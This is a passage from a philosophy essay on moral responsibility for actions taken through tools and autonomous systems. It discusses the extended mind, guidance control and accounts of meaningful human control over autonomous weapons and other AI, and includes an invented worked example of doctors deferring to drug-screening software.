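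Shepherd's second condition resembles reasons-responsiveness, because both concern what would happen in other circumstances. But Shepherd keeps the goal fixed and varies the obstacles, while Fischer and Ravizza vary the reasons and ask whether the agent would give up the goal. A voyeur whose camera focuses perfectly in rain and at dusk has excellent control in Shepherd's sense, even if no reason could make him stop. Gentry takes no position on whether control matters morally.

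Delegation is the closest of Gentry's criteria to ownership. Gentry cites Miller and Parasuraman, who study how people work with robots and hold that someone who delegates part of a task keeps authority and responsibility for all of it. Gentry's own definition does not include this condition, so a shop assistant who switches on a security camera could meet the definition while thinking that only his employer is responsible for what the camera records.

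### Tools that nobody notices

A carpenter who is hammering well attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler calls a tool transparent when a skilled user experiences it this way. People also call a machine transparent when they can understand how it works, but a tool can be transparent in Wheeler's sense even if its user doesn't understand how it works. Some proponents of the extended mind have thought that a tool must be transparent in Wheeler's sense to be part of someone's mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes challenge this view in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. They also doubt that the experience of using a tool can settle whether it is part of the mind or only a causal influence on it.

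Designers often aim for transparency, but Wheeler thinks this can be risky with AI. His example is the iCart, a supermarket trolley with a display in its handle that showed shoppers which of three health categories a product belonged to. It changed how they shopped. Wheeler imagines a later model that has learned its categories with a deep neural network and shows them as colours. If the network puts a product in the wrong category, the shopper follows the colour as usual and doesn't notice the mistake.

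His evidence that this would happen is an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on a network that had learned to tell cars from other things. They altered pictures of cars so slightly that people could see no difference, and the network no longer classified them as cars. Since the researchers made these pictures on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often a network would go wrong over ordinary groceries. But the argument depends only on occasional mistakes that the shopper would have caught if she had been paying attention. A few unhealthy snacks matter little, but Wheeler is concerned about the more serious decisions people use similar systems for.

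People would lose much of a tool's benefit if it were so obtrusive that they had to think about it all the time. Wheeler also points out that a neural network's reasons for a classification are often obscure even to experts, so an obtrusive display might have little to show. He therefore looks for a "sweet spot" in between, where a person notices the tool's output without having to interrupt what she is doing. His model is a road sign. A driver who sees a sign to Edinburgh Castle can simply turn right, but she can also notice that the sign contradicts what she knows about the city.

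He finds some support in a study by Kalnikaitė and colleagues, who clipped a different device to shopping trolleys. When a shopper scanned a product, the number of lights showed how far it had travelled and their colour showed whether it was organic. A face showed how her choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device slowed them down but didn't disturb their shopping, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy.

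Wheeler takes the slowing down as evidence that the shoppers could assess the device critically. However, those who checked more products were doing what the face had prompted, which suggests that they took it seriously but doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong reading. Researchers could test this by feeding the device some false distances and counting how many shoppers questioned them.

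Wheeler's model of a safe smart machine is a road sign, which is nearly the same as Heersmink's example of a tool too loosely integrated to be part of the mind. If a tool must be transparent to be part of someone's mind, then making it easier to question may exclude it. Smart and colleagues reject that requirement, and if they are right, a person could question a tool that was still part of her mind.

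Someone who relies on a map can take responsibility for that habit and still follow it without thinking, as people do with habits that involve no tools. Like a nurse who automatically copies doses from a chart, she may then miss a reason to stop, even though the habit is fully her own.

### An implant and a diagnostic program

A brain-computer interface records brain activity, and a program called a decoder turns it into commands for a machine. Suppose a man who can't move his arms uses one to control a robotic arm by imagining the movements he wants. The interface does well on nearly all of Heersmink's dimensions. The decoder has learned from his own brain signals, he uses it all day, and after some months, when he reaches for a cup, he thinks about the cup and no longer about the arm. If the arm corrects its own grip, it also meets Gentry's criteria, because his intention to drink entails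 grasping the cup.

One day a visitor annoys him. He imagines throwing the cup at her, without intending to, and the decoder treats this as a command. The interface is as well integrated as before, and part of it is inside his skull, but the throw didn't come from a decision. He may have taken responsibility for what he decides to do with the arm, but it is doubtful that this covers a process that bypasses his decisions. On Shepherd's account, he also lacked control, because he never intended the throw. He could still be partly to blame if he knew that the decoder sometimes did this and left it on when the visitor arrived.

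A physician's signature on a medical report doesn't prove that she has taken responsibility for the process behind it. Suppose a radiologist accepts nearly all the suggestions of a program that marks suspicious areas on scans. She might sign her reports only because her hospital requires it, while thinking it unfair for anyone to blame her for the program's mistakes. In that case she doesn't own the process in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, although the patient can still reasonably expect an explanation from her.

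Even if she sincerely accepts the blame, her evidence has to support this view of herself. She doesn't need to know the program's code. But suppose the program regularly misses one kind of tumour. If the hospital told her and she kept using it as before, she took responsibility for a process she knew was faulty. If the hospital kept it from her, she may have accepted blame for a much more reliable process than the one she was using. Their theory doesn't specify how wrong a person can be about a process and still own it.

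### When someone else alters the tool

Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook from 53rd Street to 43rd while he sleeps. They report Carter's distinction between manipulating a mind by adding beliefs and manipulating it by erasing them. This intruder seems to have done both. Suppose Otto has promised to meet his sister at the museum. He goes to 43rd Street, and she waits for an hour.

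Nobody should blame Otto, but the reason depends on what the notebook is. If it is only a tool, the intruder deceived him, as if by turning a street sign round, and his ignorance excuses him. If the entry was one of his beliefs, the intruder changed his mind directly, without giving him any reason. That is closer to what the scientists did to Judith, and Fischer and Ravizza could treat the mechanism as manipulated and therefore not his.

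The comparison with Judith is imperfect because the scientists gave her a powerful new urge, while the intruder changed one address in Otto's notebook and left his way of finding addresses as it was. If the mechanism Otto owns is the process of looking things up in his notebook and acting on them, then he acted from his own mechanism with a false address in it. Ignorance seems the better excuse, even on the extended view. The case would be different if the intruder had rewritten the whole notebook to make Otto serve someone else's plans.

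An intruder who tampers with Otto's notebook while he sleeps wrongs him whether or not the notebook is part of his mind. Heersmink, like Clark and Chalmers, compares such tampering to interfering with Otto's memory, provided the notebook is part of his cognitive system. But he also says that an artifact is part of someone's cognitive system only while they are using it, and Otto was asleep. Heersmink could reply that the wrong depends on how much Otto relies on the notebook over time. That is reasonable, but it makes his view of tampering depend less on whether the notebook was part of Otto's mind then.

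Secrecy alone doesn't make a change objectionable. The company that corrected the basketball figures also changed what its customer believed without asking her, and she would probably have complained if it had left the figures uncorrected. Clowes and colleagues cite Vold and Hernández-Orallo's view that manufacturers need informed consent before they update a device that has become part of someone's mind, but they are not convinced that telling users about such corrections would achieve much. Users would also lose some privacy, because the company would have to know who they are in order to tell them. A ban on all unrequested changes would be especially odd if Otto relied on his sister's memory instead of a notebook, because she would need his permission to change her mind.

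Gentry's criterion of reasonable expectation is more useful here. If a driver expects her GPS to change her route when it finds a faster one, she and the GPS can still form an extended control system after it does so. Gentry sees a problem if she didn't expect any changes, or if the new route takes her nowhere near her destination. One could say something similar about ownership. A driver who takes responsibility for following her GPS has accepted a process that reroutes her to save time, but she hasn't accepted an update that makes it send her past restaurants that have paid for the traffic.

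Without a rule for telling mechanisms apart, it is hard to say whether the update created a new mechanism or only a flaw in the old one. The question may come to matter less if she notices that every journey now takes her past the same restaurant and keeps following the directions anyway, because it is then harder for her to say that the process isn't hers.

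## The 2018 extension of guidance control to autonomous systems

Autonomous weapons, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the 2010s, campaigners and several governments demanded that such weapons stay under *meaningful human control*. Richard Moyes of the organisation Article 36 had coined the phrase, but for some years hardly anyone spelled out what it required. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control to try to define the kind of control that keeps humans responsible for what an autonomous system does.

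Putting a person "in the loop" does not guarantee control of this kind. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she may know nothing about the target. If nobody else knows enough either, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory because it doesn't base responsibility on a special human power to escape the influence of causes. Under this theory, handing a decision to a machine doesn't automatically remove responsibility for it. They take no position on whether Fischer and Ravizza are right about responsibility in general.

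### From the mind to the weapon in two sentences

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about processes in one person's mind or brain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of control to weapons in two sentences. In the first, they report that an influential part of cognitive science and philosophy denies that any brain mechanism represents our decisions, actions or even character traits, and describes the mind as extended, embedded and embodied. They cite Clark and Chalmers and Mark Alfano's book on character. In the second, they infer that the idea of control may and should also include artifacts and engineering systems. They add that "if we consider autonomous (weapon) systems as part of the decision-making mechanisms" through which people act, Fischer and Ravizza's conditions may provide the basis for an account of meaningful human control.

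The main text never returns to Clark and Chalmers, and it contains no argument that a weapon is part of anyone's mechanism. The first sentence is also stronger than Clark and Chalmers's own claim, since they located most of Otto's thinking in his brain. It also conflates the extended view with the rival embedded view, according to which the weapon stays outside the mind.

A missile would also meet few of the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. A commander might use a given type of missile once in her career, and after launching it she may have no way to consult it. She might trust it completely, but that would satisfy only one of the conditions.

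The "if" may reflect a modelling decision. Engineers often treat a driver and a car as one system when they design brakes, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want an account that designers can use. That is a reasonable motive for drawing the system's boundary widely, but it doesn't show that the commander is responsible, because an engineer could just as easily draw the boundary around the weapon, the commander and the manufacturer.

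To support the claim that control should include artifacts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a 2014 chapter by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, *Who's Afraid of Robots? Fear of Automation and the Ideal of Direct Control*. Its subtitle suggests another way to support the extension, which is to give up the ideal of direct control. This requires no theory of the mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make an argument of this sort in the 2018 paper when they discuss Roorda, who thinks that commanders can keep control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. They doubt that current procedures are enough, but they agree that a person can control an attack without being close to it in space or time. They add that whether someone is in control depends partly on her position in a recognised system of duties. A general may be responsible for an attack because it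 was her job to authorise it, regardless of where the boundary of her mind lies.

### From reasons-responsiveness to tracking

The first condition of the account, *tracking*, replaces reasons-responsiveness. The word comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P when four things are true:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
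4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the third condition with a tennis match. A viewer comes back from making coffee, sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, and switches off convinced that Federer has won. But rain had interrupted the match, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The viewer's belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

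A weapon has to track both the facts and human moral reasons. It must be able to detect children at the target if they were there, and it must not report any if they weren't. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the weapon should hold its fire when it detects them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices lie between the human and the effects.

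Good past results are not enough. The paper describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" applies Nozick's conditions to a weapon and says that the method itself would "believe" that children are present. In Nozick's theory, the person believes, and the method is only her way of finding out. Extended cognition would close this gap if a commander could be said to believe what her weapon detects. Suppose the weapon detects children and turns back while the commander who launched it is asleep. She probably doesn't believe that there are children at the target in the way that Otto believes what is in his notebook, since she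 has no access to what the weapon has detected. But the account doesn't require her to believe it. The weapon turned back for a reason that she would have accepted, which is enough for tracking.

Tracking is also stricter than the condition it replaces. Nozick's conditionals concern what *would* happen, so they resemble the strong reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza rejected as too demanding. Machines, unlike people, don't have weakness of will, so a strict standard seems fair for them. But the system that has to track includes its human operators. If an operator sees the children, knows he should abort and doesn't, the system has failed to respond, and on a strict reading it was out of human control just when he was most to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can avoid this because they require tracking only on a sufficient number of occasions, and that number depends on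 the context.

They also suggest that designers can secure tracking by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane that cyclists couldn't enter. This is sensible planning, but it doesn't make the car any better at responding to cyclists. If a cyclist got into the lane, the car might well hit her. Tracking has improved only if the lane counts as part of the system. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, confirms that the framework uses "system" this broadly, to cover the vehicle, its operators, the traffic environment and the laws. The mechanism has now grown from a brain to a car to a road network, and the example of Otto's notebook is a poor guide to anything that large.

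### From ownership to tracing

The second condition, *tracing*, replaces ownership. Its name comes from cases like a driver who hits someone when he is too drunk to control his car. We blame him because we can trace the accident to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace the accident to that person instead.

Fischer and Ravizza treated this idea, which they applied to the sleeping Betty, separately from ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two and extend them to cases with several people and an intelligent machine.

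One of their examples is a collision avoidance system, which steers an aircraft out of the path of another. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. Van den Hoven had argued in 1998 that a pilot should find out beforehand whether her equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she doesn't, and later can't avoid a collision, we can trace the accident to that omission. But no pilot can check everything herself, so she has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If she did her part and they didn't do theirs, they may be responsible instead. Designers also have a duty to build equipment that pilots can check without undue difficulty.

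The tracing condition differs from ownership in several ways.

| | Ownership | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must meet it | The person whose action it is | At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system |
| What she must understand | That her decisions have effects in the world | What the system can do and what effects its use may have |
| What she must accept about others | That she is a fair target of their reactions | That they may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of the system's effects and her role |
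| Whether she must actually hold these views | Yes, and on appropriate evidence | No, it is enough that she is in a position to |

The second row makes tracing more demanding than ownership, because Fischer and Ravizza let people own mechanisms whose workings they knew little about. The last row makes it much less demanding, because a designer who has never thought about blame could satisfy the condition as long as she was in a position to realise that others might fairly blame her.

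### The programmers and the commanders

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everybody means well and tracing still fails. The programmers of a weapon know its limits well, but they don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, since no individual both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

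Commanders could easily make this mistake. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon. She would need to know its range and accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular battle, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators had been trained. Requiring this knowledge by regulation doesn't ensure that commanders have it.

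If we treat the programmers and commanders as one distributed system, it has everything that tracing requires, because someone in it knows the weapon's limits and someone else accepts responsibility. On Hutchins's approach, we could say that the system contains the knowledge and ask why it never reached the people who needed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reasonably deny that this is enough and insist that a single human being must understand the machine and her own responsibility "at the same time". Their account therefore lets any number of people and devices contribute to tracking, but requires one person to meet the tracing condition.

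The case fits awkwardly with the wording of the tracing condition, which requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand. The programmers could presumably have worked out that people would blame them if they kept quiet about a dangerous weakness, and the commanders could perhaps have asked them. If so, at least one of them met the condition, and there was no gap. There is a gap only if none of them could reasonably have known better, or if the condition requires that someone actually understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lean towards requiring actual understanding when they write that a system may be out of control if commanders don't perceive its actions as their own. This reading is also closer to Fischer and Ravizza's. But it would let a programmer prevent tracing by refusing to think about her responsibility, and we would hardly want to excuse her for that.

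### Whose mechanism is it?

Otto is the only person whose memory his notebook might be, but an autonomous system can satisfy the tracking condition by following the reasons of any relevant human, including a designer, an operator or a lawmaker. Suppose a woman is late for a wedding and tells her self-driving car to hurry, but it keeps to the speed limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it should, because they expect such cars to follow society's rules.

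If the car is part of the passenger's mechanism, that part overrides her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that fail the tracing condition to a manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to her own. To the passenger, a law-abiding car is a bit like that, even if it is right to keep to the speed limit. The car could instead belong to the lawmakers' mechanism, but they passed the law years ago and know nothing about her or the wedding. The designers chose how the car would apply the law, but they didn't choose this journey. Each of them contributed something, and we can't tell from tracking which contribution makes the mechanism someone's own.

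Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, identifies a deeper problem, which concerns the kind of reasons a system should track. A *motivating* reason is one that a person acts on, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, and it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers on meaningful human control have asked systems to follow people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp replies that Fischer and Ravizza can't have meant motivating reasons, because even a person with an irresistible addiction acts on one. She wants the high and believes the drug will produce it, but she can't respond to the facts that count against taking it.

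This is a convincing reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but it changes the verdict on another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases. A commander knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If tracking is about normative reasons, the weapon fails the condition, even though the commander is plainly to blame. The attack's illegality was a reason against carrying it out, and it made no difference to what the weapon did.

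Veluwenkamp then argues that tracking can't identify who is responsible if reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are like this. His argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
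2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play that part, because no set of reasons belongs to one person rather than another.

A child in the road is a reason for the car to stop, whether we ask the passenger, the designer or the legislator. If the car stops, it has tracked that reason, but we can't tell from this which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp doesn't claim that all reasons are agent-neutral like this one, but he thinks it would be a serious problem for a theory of control if it ruled out the many moral theories on which they are.

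Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to specify how a system should behave. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which also gives the right result for the unlawful commander. But it makes "control" an odd word for the two conditions together. He introduced meaningful human control as whatever kind of control makes an agent responsible, yet on this option someone can be fully responsible for a system that fails one of the two conditions necessary for such control.

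The problem didn't arise in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because they started with a person and asked about her mechanism. Its responsiveness to reasons was never meant to show whose it was. People began using the reasons to identify who was responsible only after they had extended the mechanism to something that many people share. Veluwenkamp's repair rightly returns the question of who is responsible to tracing, the successor to ownership, but tracing can't fully answer it either. A safety inspector might understand a car perfectly and accept that others could fairly blame her for approving it. She satisfies both parts of the tracing condition and may be partly responsible for a crash, but the car has not become part of the mechanism she acts from.

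Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons can meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, because owning a mechanism involves belonging to a community whose members hold one another to account and ask one another for reasons. This is a good argument against blaming the weapon. It doesn't rule out a wide mechanism, since the owner would be a person and the weapon only a part of the mechanism. But it does make ownership harder. If Battaglia is right, a commander who owns such a mechanism has to be ready to answer when the victims' families ask why the weapon targeted that house.

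### When the reasons don't settle the matter

Some choices have no best answer even when all the relevant reasons are known. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet they aren't exactly equal in value. If they were, a slightly higher salary at the law firm would make law the better choice, and usually it doesn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common. A system could identify every relevant reason, weigh each one properly, and still have no basis for choosing between the options.

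He makes this an objection to Veluwenkamp, because normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle what to do. He also doubts that a system should ignore all other reasons. It seems right for a self-driving car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But suppose a gambler tells his car to take him to the casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. It is not obvious that the car should refuse to drive him, even though his decision is terrible.

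Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how close they are to the action. A driver's intention to turn the wheel is close, while a general aim like getting home safely is further away. A designer could add a rule that a closer reason never overrides a more general one. This rule would stop a driver from steering into another car, but it wouldn't help when two general aims of the same rank conflict.

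For people acting on their own, ties like this don't threaten responsibility. Someone who becomes a lawyer is responsible for that choice even though her reasons would equally have allowed a career as a clarinetist. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, thinks people shape their own lives through such choices. On her view, a person can give herself a new reason to take one of the options by committing herself to it. Nobody makes that commitment when a machine picks the option.

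One example in this literature is an operation that would prolong a patient's life but leave her in severe pain. Suppose the reasons allow either choice, and a hospital's program recommends operating. If the doctor simply follows the program, it is hard to say that he chose. He could still own this way of deciding if he knew that the program had picked more or less at random, just as people can own deciding by coin toss. But a recommendation normally looks like the result of weighing the reasons, so he would have no cause to suspect that they had left the choice open.

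Kozlovski argues that underdetermination is a problem for tracing as well. To show why reasons matter for tracing, he uses a case from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects April because an accredited hiring program recommended it, and he can't see that the program is biased against Black women. Kozlovski says that Herbert isn't blameworthy, since he couldn't have known that he was discriminating. He adds that Herbert can't explain the decision and that it wouldn't be fair to call him a racist because of it. One common remedy is to have programs give reasons for their recommendations. In a case of underdetermination, an accurate program would have to report that either option was acceptable. The doctor would then know that the choice was still open and could put it to the patient. Kozlovski leaves a general solution to future work.

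### Control without tracking

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people control many things that track no moral reasons. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it keeps the room at that temperature. One day he is expecting a colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. This gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat can't detect that reason.

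To answer the objection that a thermostat is merely automatic, Wood imagines a smarter one that has learned to estimate how warm he feels. It adjusts the room until he feels as if it were 72 degrees. On the day of the visit he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood says the thermostat was under his control even if he could change the setting only in the early morning. He failed in a duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

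Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they require the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to reasons, and that Wood could have responded in the morning by choosing a different setting. They also say that the relevant reasons depend on the kind of system, so a car needn't track the norms of nursing. A domestic thermostat may likewise not need to track the health of visitors. The example still refutes the idea that the device itself must respond to every moral reason its user has. Some of their remarks about weapons suggest this idea, such as the complaint that robots can't follow the reasoning international law requires. Wood points out that the law requires this reasoning from the people who use weapons, not from the weapons themselves.

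The thermostat example also suggests that the 2018 account could do without extended cognition. On Fischer and Ravizza's two-stage account, Wood's decision about the setting is the inner stage, and the thermostat belongs to the outer process that leads from his hand to the temperature. If he had chosen a higher setting, the room would have been warmer. This is enough to make him a candidate for blame, even if the thermostat is not part of his mind or his mechanism. The same is true of a missile, at least with respect to its flight.

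Wood applies this to weapons that nobody can recall or override after launch. He borrows a distinction between the firing loop, in which the weapon attacks, and the policy loop, in which people set the rules it will follow, and he thinks control belongs in the policy loop. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving their machines. This is the same strategy as giving a self-driving car its own lane. Wood is closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven here than he suggests, because all three let people make up for what a machine can't distinguish by choosing where it operates.

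Wood also distinguishes control over a tool from control over the outcome. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, and uses it with gross negligence, even though she doesn't control where the bullets land. If controlling a tool required controlling the outcome, he says, a soldier would lose control of his rifle whenever the wind blew.

### Extending the will and offloading it

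Wood proposes to replace tracking with the question of whether a machine extends its user's will. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that does this, the weapon carries out what he had already decided. Wood calls it a *will-extending* system. The user must be competent, which means he understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and knows how to limit it. He need not be certain of the result, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot be certain that only enemies are inside.

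A *will-offloading* system does the reverse. Wood's main example is software that sorts through large amounts of intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst. Wood thinks this kind of system can be the more dangerous of the two to human control, although it is safer by the usual standards because it has no effect on the world unless a human acts on its advice. The analyst sees the recommendation first, and it influences everything she thinks afterwards. If she also believes that the software judges better than she does, she may end up approving whatever it proposes. In his view she is then no longer acting as a moral agent, although she makes every final decision herself.

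This usefully corrects the assumption that a human who approves each attack must be in control. It also fits the cockpit case, where the pilot's ability to recognise reasons depended on what information reached her before she decided. But the distinction is less clear-cut than the two names suggest. Wood calls his presentation a brief first look, and accepts that good design and training can make recommendation software improve an analyst's judgement. So the difference lies largely in how people use a system. A commander who launches a weapon with the factory settings, without reading them, has handed over as much of the decision as the analyst has. And the soldier who wants to destroy the tanks in the grid square may have learned about them from a program that recommends targets, in which case his weapon would extend a will he had already partly offloaded.

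Someone who defers to a machine has not necessarily stopped acting as an agent. An analyst may have good evidence that the software is more accurate than she is, and decide for that reason to follow it in certain kinds of cases. Even if she defers out of laziness, the habit is hers, and she could have broken it. If offloading removed her control, and with it her responsibility, the least careful analysts would have the best excuse. The older idea of tracing avoids this result, because we can blame her for having let herself fall into approving whatever the software recommends.

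Wood's competence condition leaves a similar doubt about the commanders who overrate their weapon. They don't know it well enough for it to extend their will, so by his test they don't control it. Yet he holds that the person firing into the air is negligent but still in control, and the commanders may have been negligent too, if they skipped training that was available to them. He also assumes that commanders act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't keep learning after launch. These limits are fair for an argument that such weapons *can* be under control, but they exclude many hard cases.

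The word "extend" in Wood's theory has little to do with the extended mind. The analyst's software could meet Clark's conditions of constant use, ready access and automatic trust, yet Wood would say that she has given up her will to it. The missile, which does extend the soldier's will in Wood's sense, probably fails the conditions of constant use and ready access. If that is right, the passage citing Clark and Chalmers is the part of the 2018 account that helps least with autonomous systems, which the account was written to address.

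## How moving the boundary changes the verdict

Whether a machine counts as part of someone's mechanism matters for responsibility only if it changes what we should conclude about somebody. The following example is invented, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

### Ten reasons to withhold a drug

A hospital's software reads patients' records and flags anyone who should not get a certain drug. In each of ten situations there is a sufficient reason to withhold it. In situation 1 the patient has refused the drug, and in situation 2 a nurse has typed into the notes that a related drug once stopped the patient's breathing. A doctor who reads the notes would find the reason in situations 1 to 4. The software reads only coded entries, such as test results and prescriptions, and flags the patient in situations 3 to 9. In situation 10 the supplier has mislabelled the vials, and nobody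 at the hospital could know.

Nadia reads the notes and withholds the drug if either she or the software finds a reason. Colin could read the notes as well as she does, but he doesn't bother, and he withholds the drug only when he sees a flag from the software. One week the software fails and raises no flags, and the screen looks just as it does for a patient who can safely have the drug.

| Doctor | Software working | Software failing silently |
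|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Withholds in nine situations (1 to 9) | Withholds in four (1 to 4) |
| Colin | Withholds in seven situations (3 to 9) | Withholds in none |

During that week Colin gives the drug to a patient in situation 5, whose kidneys are too weak for it, and she becomes seriously ill.

If the mechanism is wide, Colin acted from a process made up of his habit of deferring and the software. To test that process, we keep both the same, including the fault, and vary the reasons. He gives the drug all ten times. Presumably he would stop if the patient shouted that the drug would kill her, but then he would be acting on what he heard instead of the screen, which is arguably a different mechanism. So the process he acted from did not respond to reasons, and his excuse is that he had lost control.

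If we use the narrow mechanism, the software is part of Colin's circumstances, so we can ask what he would have done if it had shown him a flag. He would have seen it and withheld the drug, so his control was intact and his excuse is ignorance. That excuse may be poor, because if the software normally flags one patient in twenty, he might have wondered why it had flagged nobody since Monday.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that neither loss of control nor ignorance excuses someone who is responsible for it. Colin chose to rely on the software alone, so we may be able to trace the harm to that choice. We can therefore end up blaming him under either boundary. If we draw the mechanism narrowly, we ask what he could have noticed that week, whereas if we draw it widely, we ask when he stopped reading the notes and what he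 then knew about how the software could fail.

The excuse of lost control also depends on how finely we describe the mechanism. If the mechanism was "deferring to this software", the same kind of mechanism operates when the software works, and it responds in seven situations. It responds in none only if the mechanism was "deferring to this software in its broken state". Fischer and Ravizza have no rule for choosing between these descriptions. We make a similar choice about brains. A moment's forgetfulness doesn't give someone a new mechanism, but a severe stroke might. A week without flags seems more like a stroke, and a single missed flag more like forgetfulness.

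Nadia would also have given the drug if she had treated the patient in situation 5 that week. But her mechanism still responds in four situations when the software is broken, so her excuse is ignorance whichever boundary we use. If we use the wide mechanism, the less careful doctor therefore has an excuse that the more careful one lacks, unless we trace his loss of control back to his own choice.

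### A harm that the working software misses

In situation 2, the software is working again when Colin gives the drug to a patient, and she stops breathing. The software didn't flag the drug because the warning was only in the nurse's note.

With the software working, the wide mechanism responds in seven of the ten situations. Fischer and Ravizza require the responses to form an understandable pattern, not to reach a certain percentage. Colin's seven cases form such a pattern because the software finds reasons in the coded part of the record. A program that also responded in situations 1 and 2, but missed weak kidneys in patients born in odd-numbered years, might succeed more often and still lack an understandable pattern.

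Some of the reasons must also be moral. The danger to the patient is presumably a moral reason, so Colin's mechanism probably meets this requirement, even though it can't register that a patient has refused the drug. He therefore had guidance control in situation 2 on the wide mechanism, as he did on the narrow one.

The test keeps fixed the process he acted from, and that process did not include reading the notes. So he did not have control just because his own reading would have caught the warning. His ability to read the notes bears on his ignorance instead, because it shows how easily he could have avoided it. A visiting doctor with no access to the notes could have deferred to the software in the same way, and she would have a much better excuse. In situation 10 both doctors have a good excuse wherever we draw the boundary.

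### Borrowed responsiveness and borrowed excuses

A careful doctor at a hospital without the software would withhold the drug in four situations, while Colin, who may not understand any of the reasons behind the software's flags, withholds it in seven. If the mechanism includes the software, he therefore responds to more reasons than she does, although the software accounts for the entire difference.

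Most of what doctors know came from other people, so borrowing isn't always suspect. But a doctor who has learned from a textbook that a drug harms weak kidneys can apply this to a patient the book never mentions, while Colin can only wait for the next flag. If he withholds the drug in situation 7 and saves the patient's life, he deserves some credit for following a reliable warning, but not the credit due to someone who worked out what was wrong.

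Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a smart tennis racket that adjusts its user's movements to improve her play. She may feel completely at one with it, yet it intervenes in her strokes at a scale she isn't fully aware of. They argue that the usual tests of integration assume a passive environment, in which a tool the user no longer notices is simply carrying out her intentions. The racket isn't passive, so if she plays a shot she could never have played alone, a smooth feeling is poor evidence that the skill was hers.

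If we count the software as part of Colin's mechanism, he gets credit for its responsiveness when it works and an excuse when it fails silently. These verdicts are consistent, because we treat natural abilities in much the same way. We admire a doctor's memory and excuse her if a stroke destroys it. But she couldn't have kept a second memory in reserve, while Colin could have gone on reading the notes.

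Even if Colin sincerely accepted blame for whatever he does on the software's advice, that wouldn't give him control through a process that doesn't respond to reasons. If we judge him by the wide mechanism, he can be to blame only for something he did earlier.

### One model in many people's mechanisms

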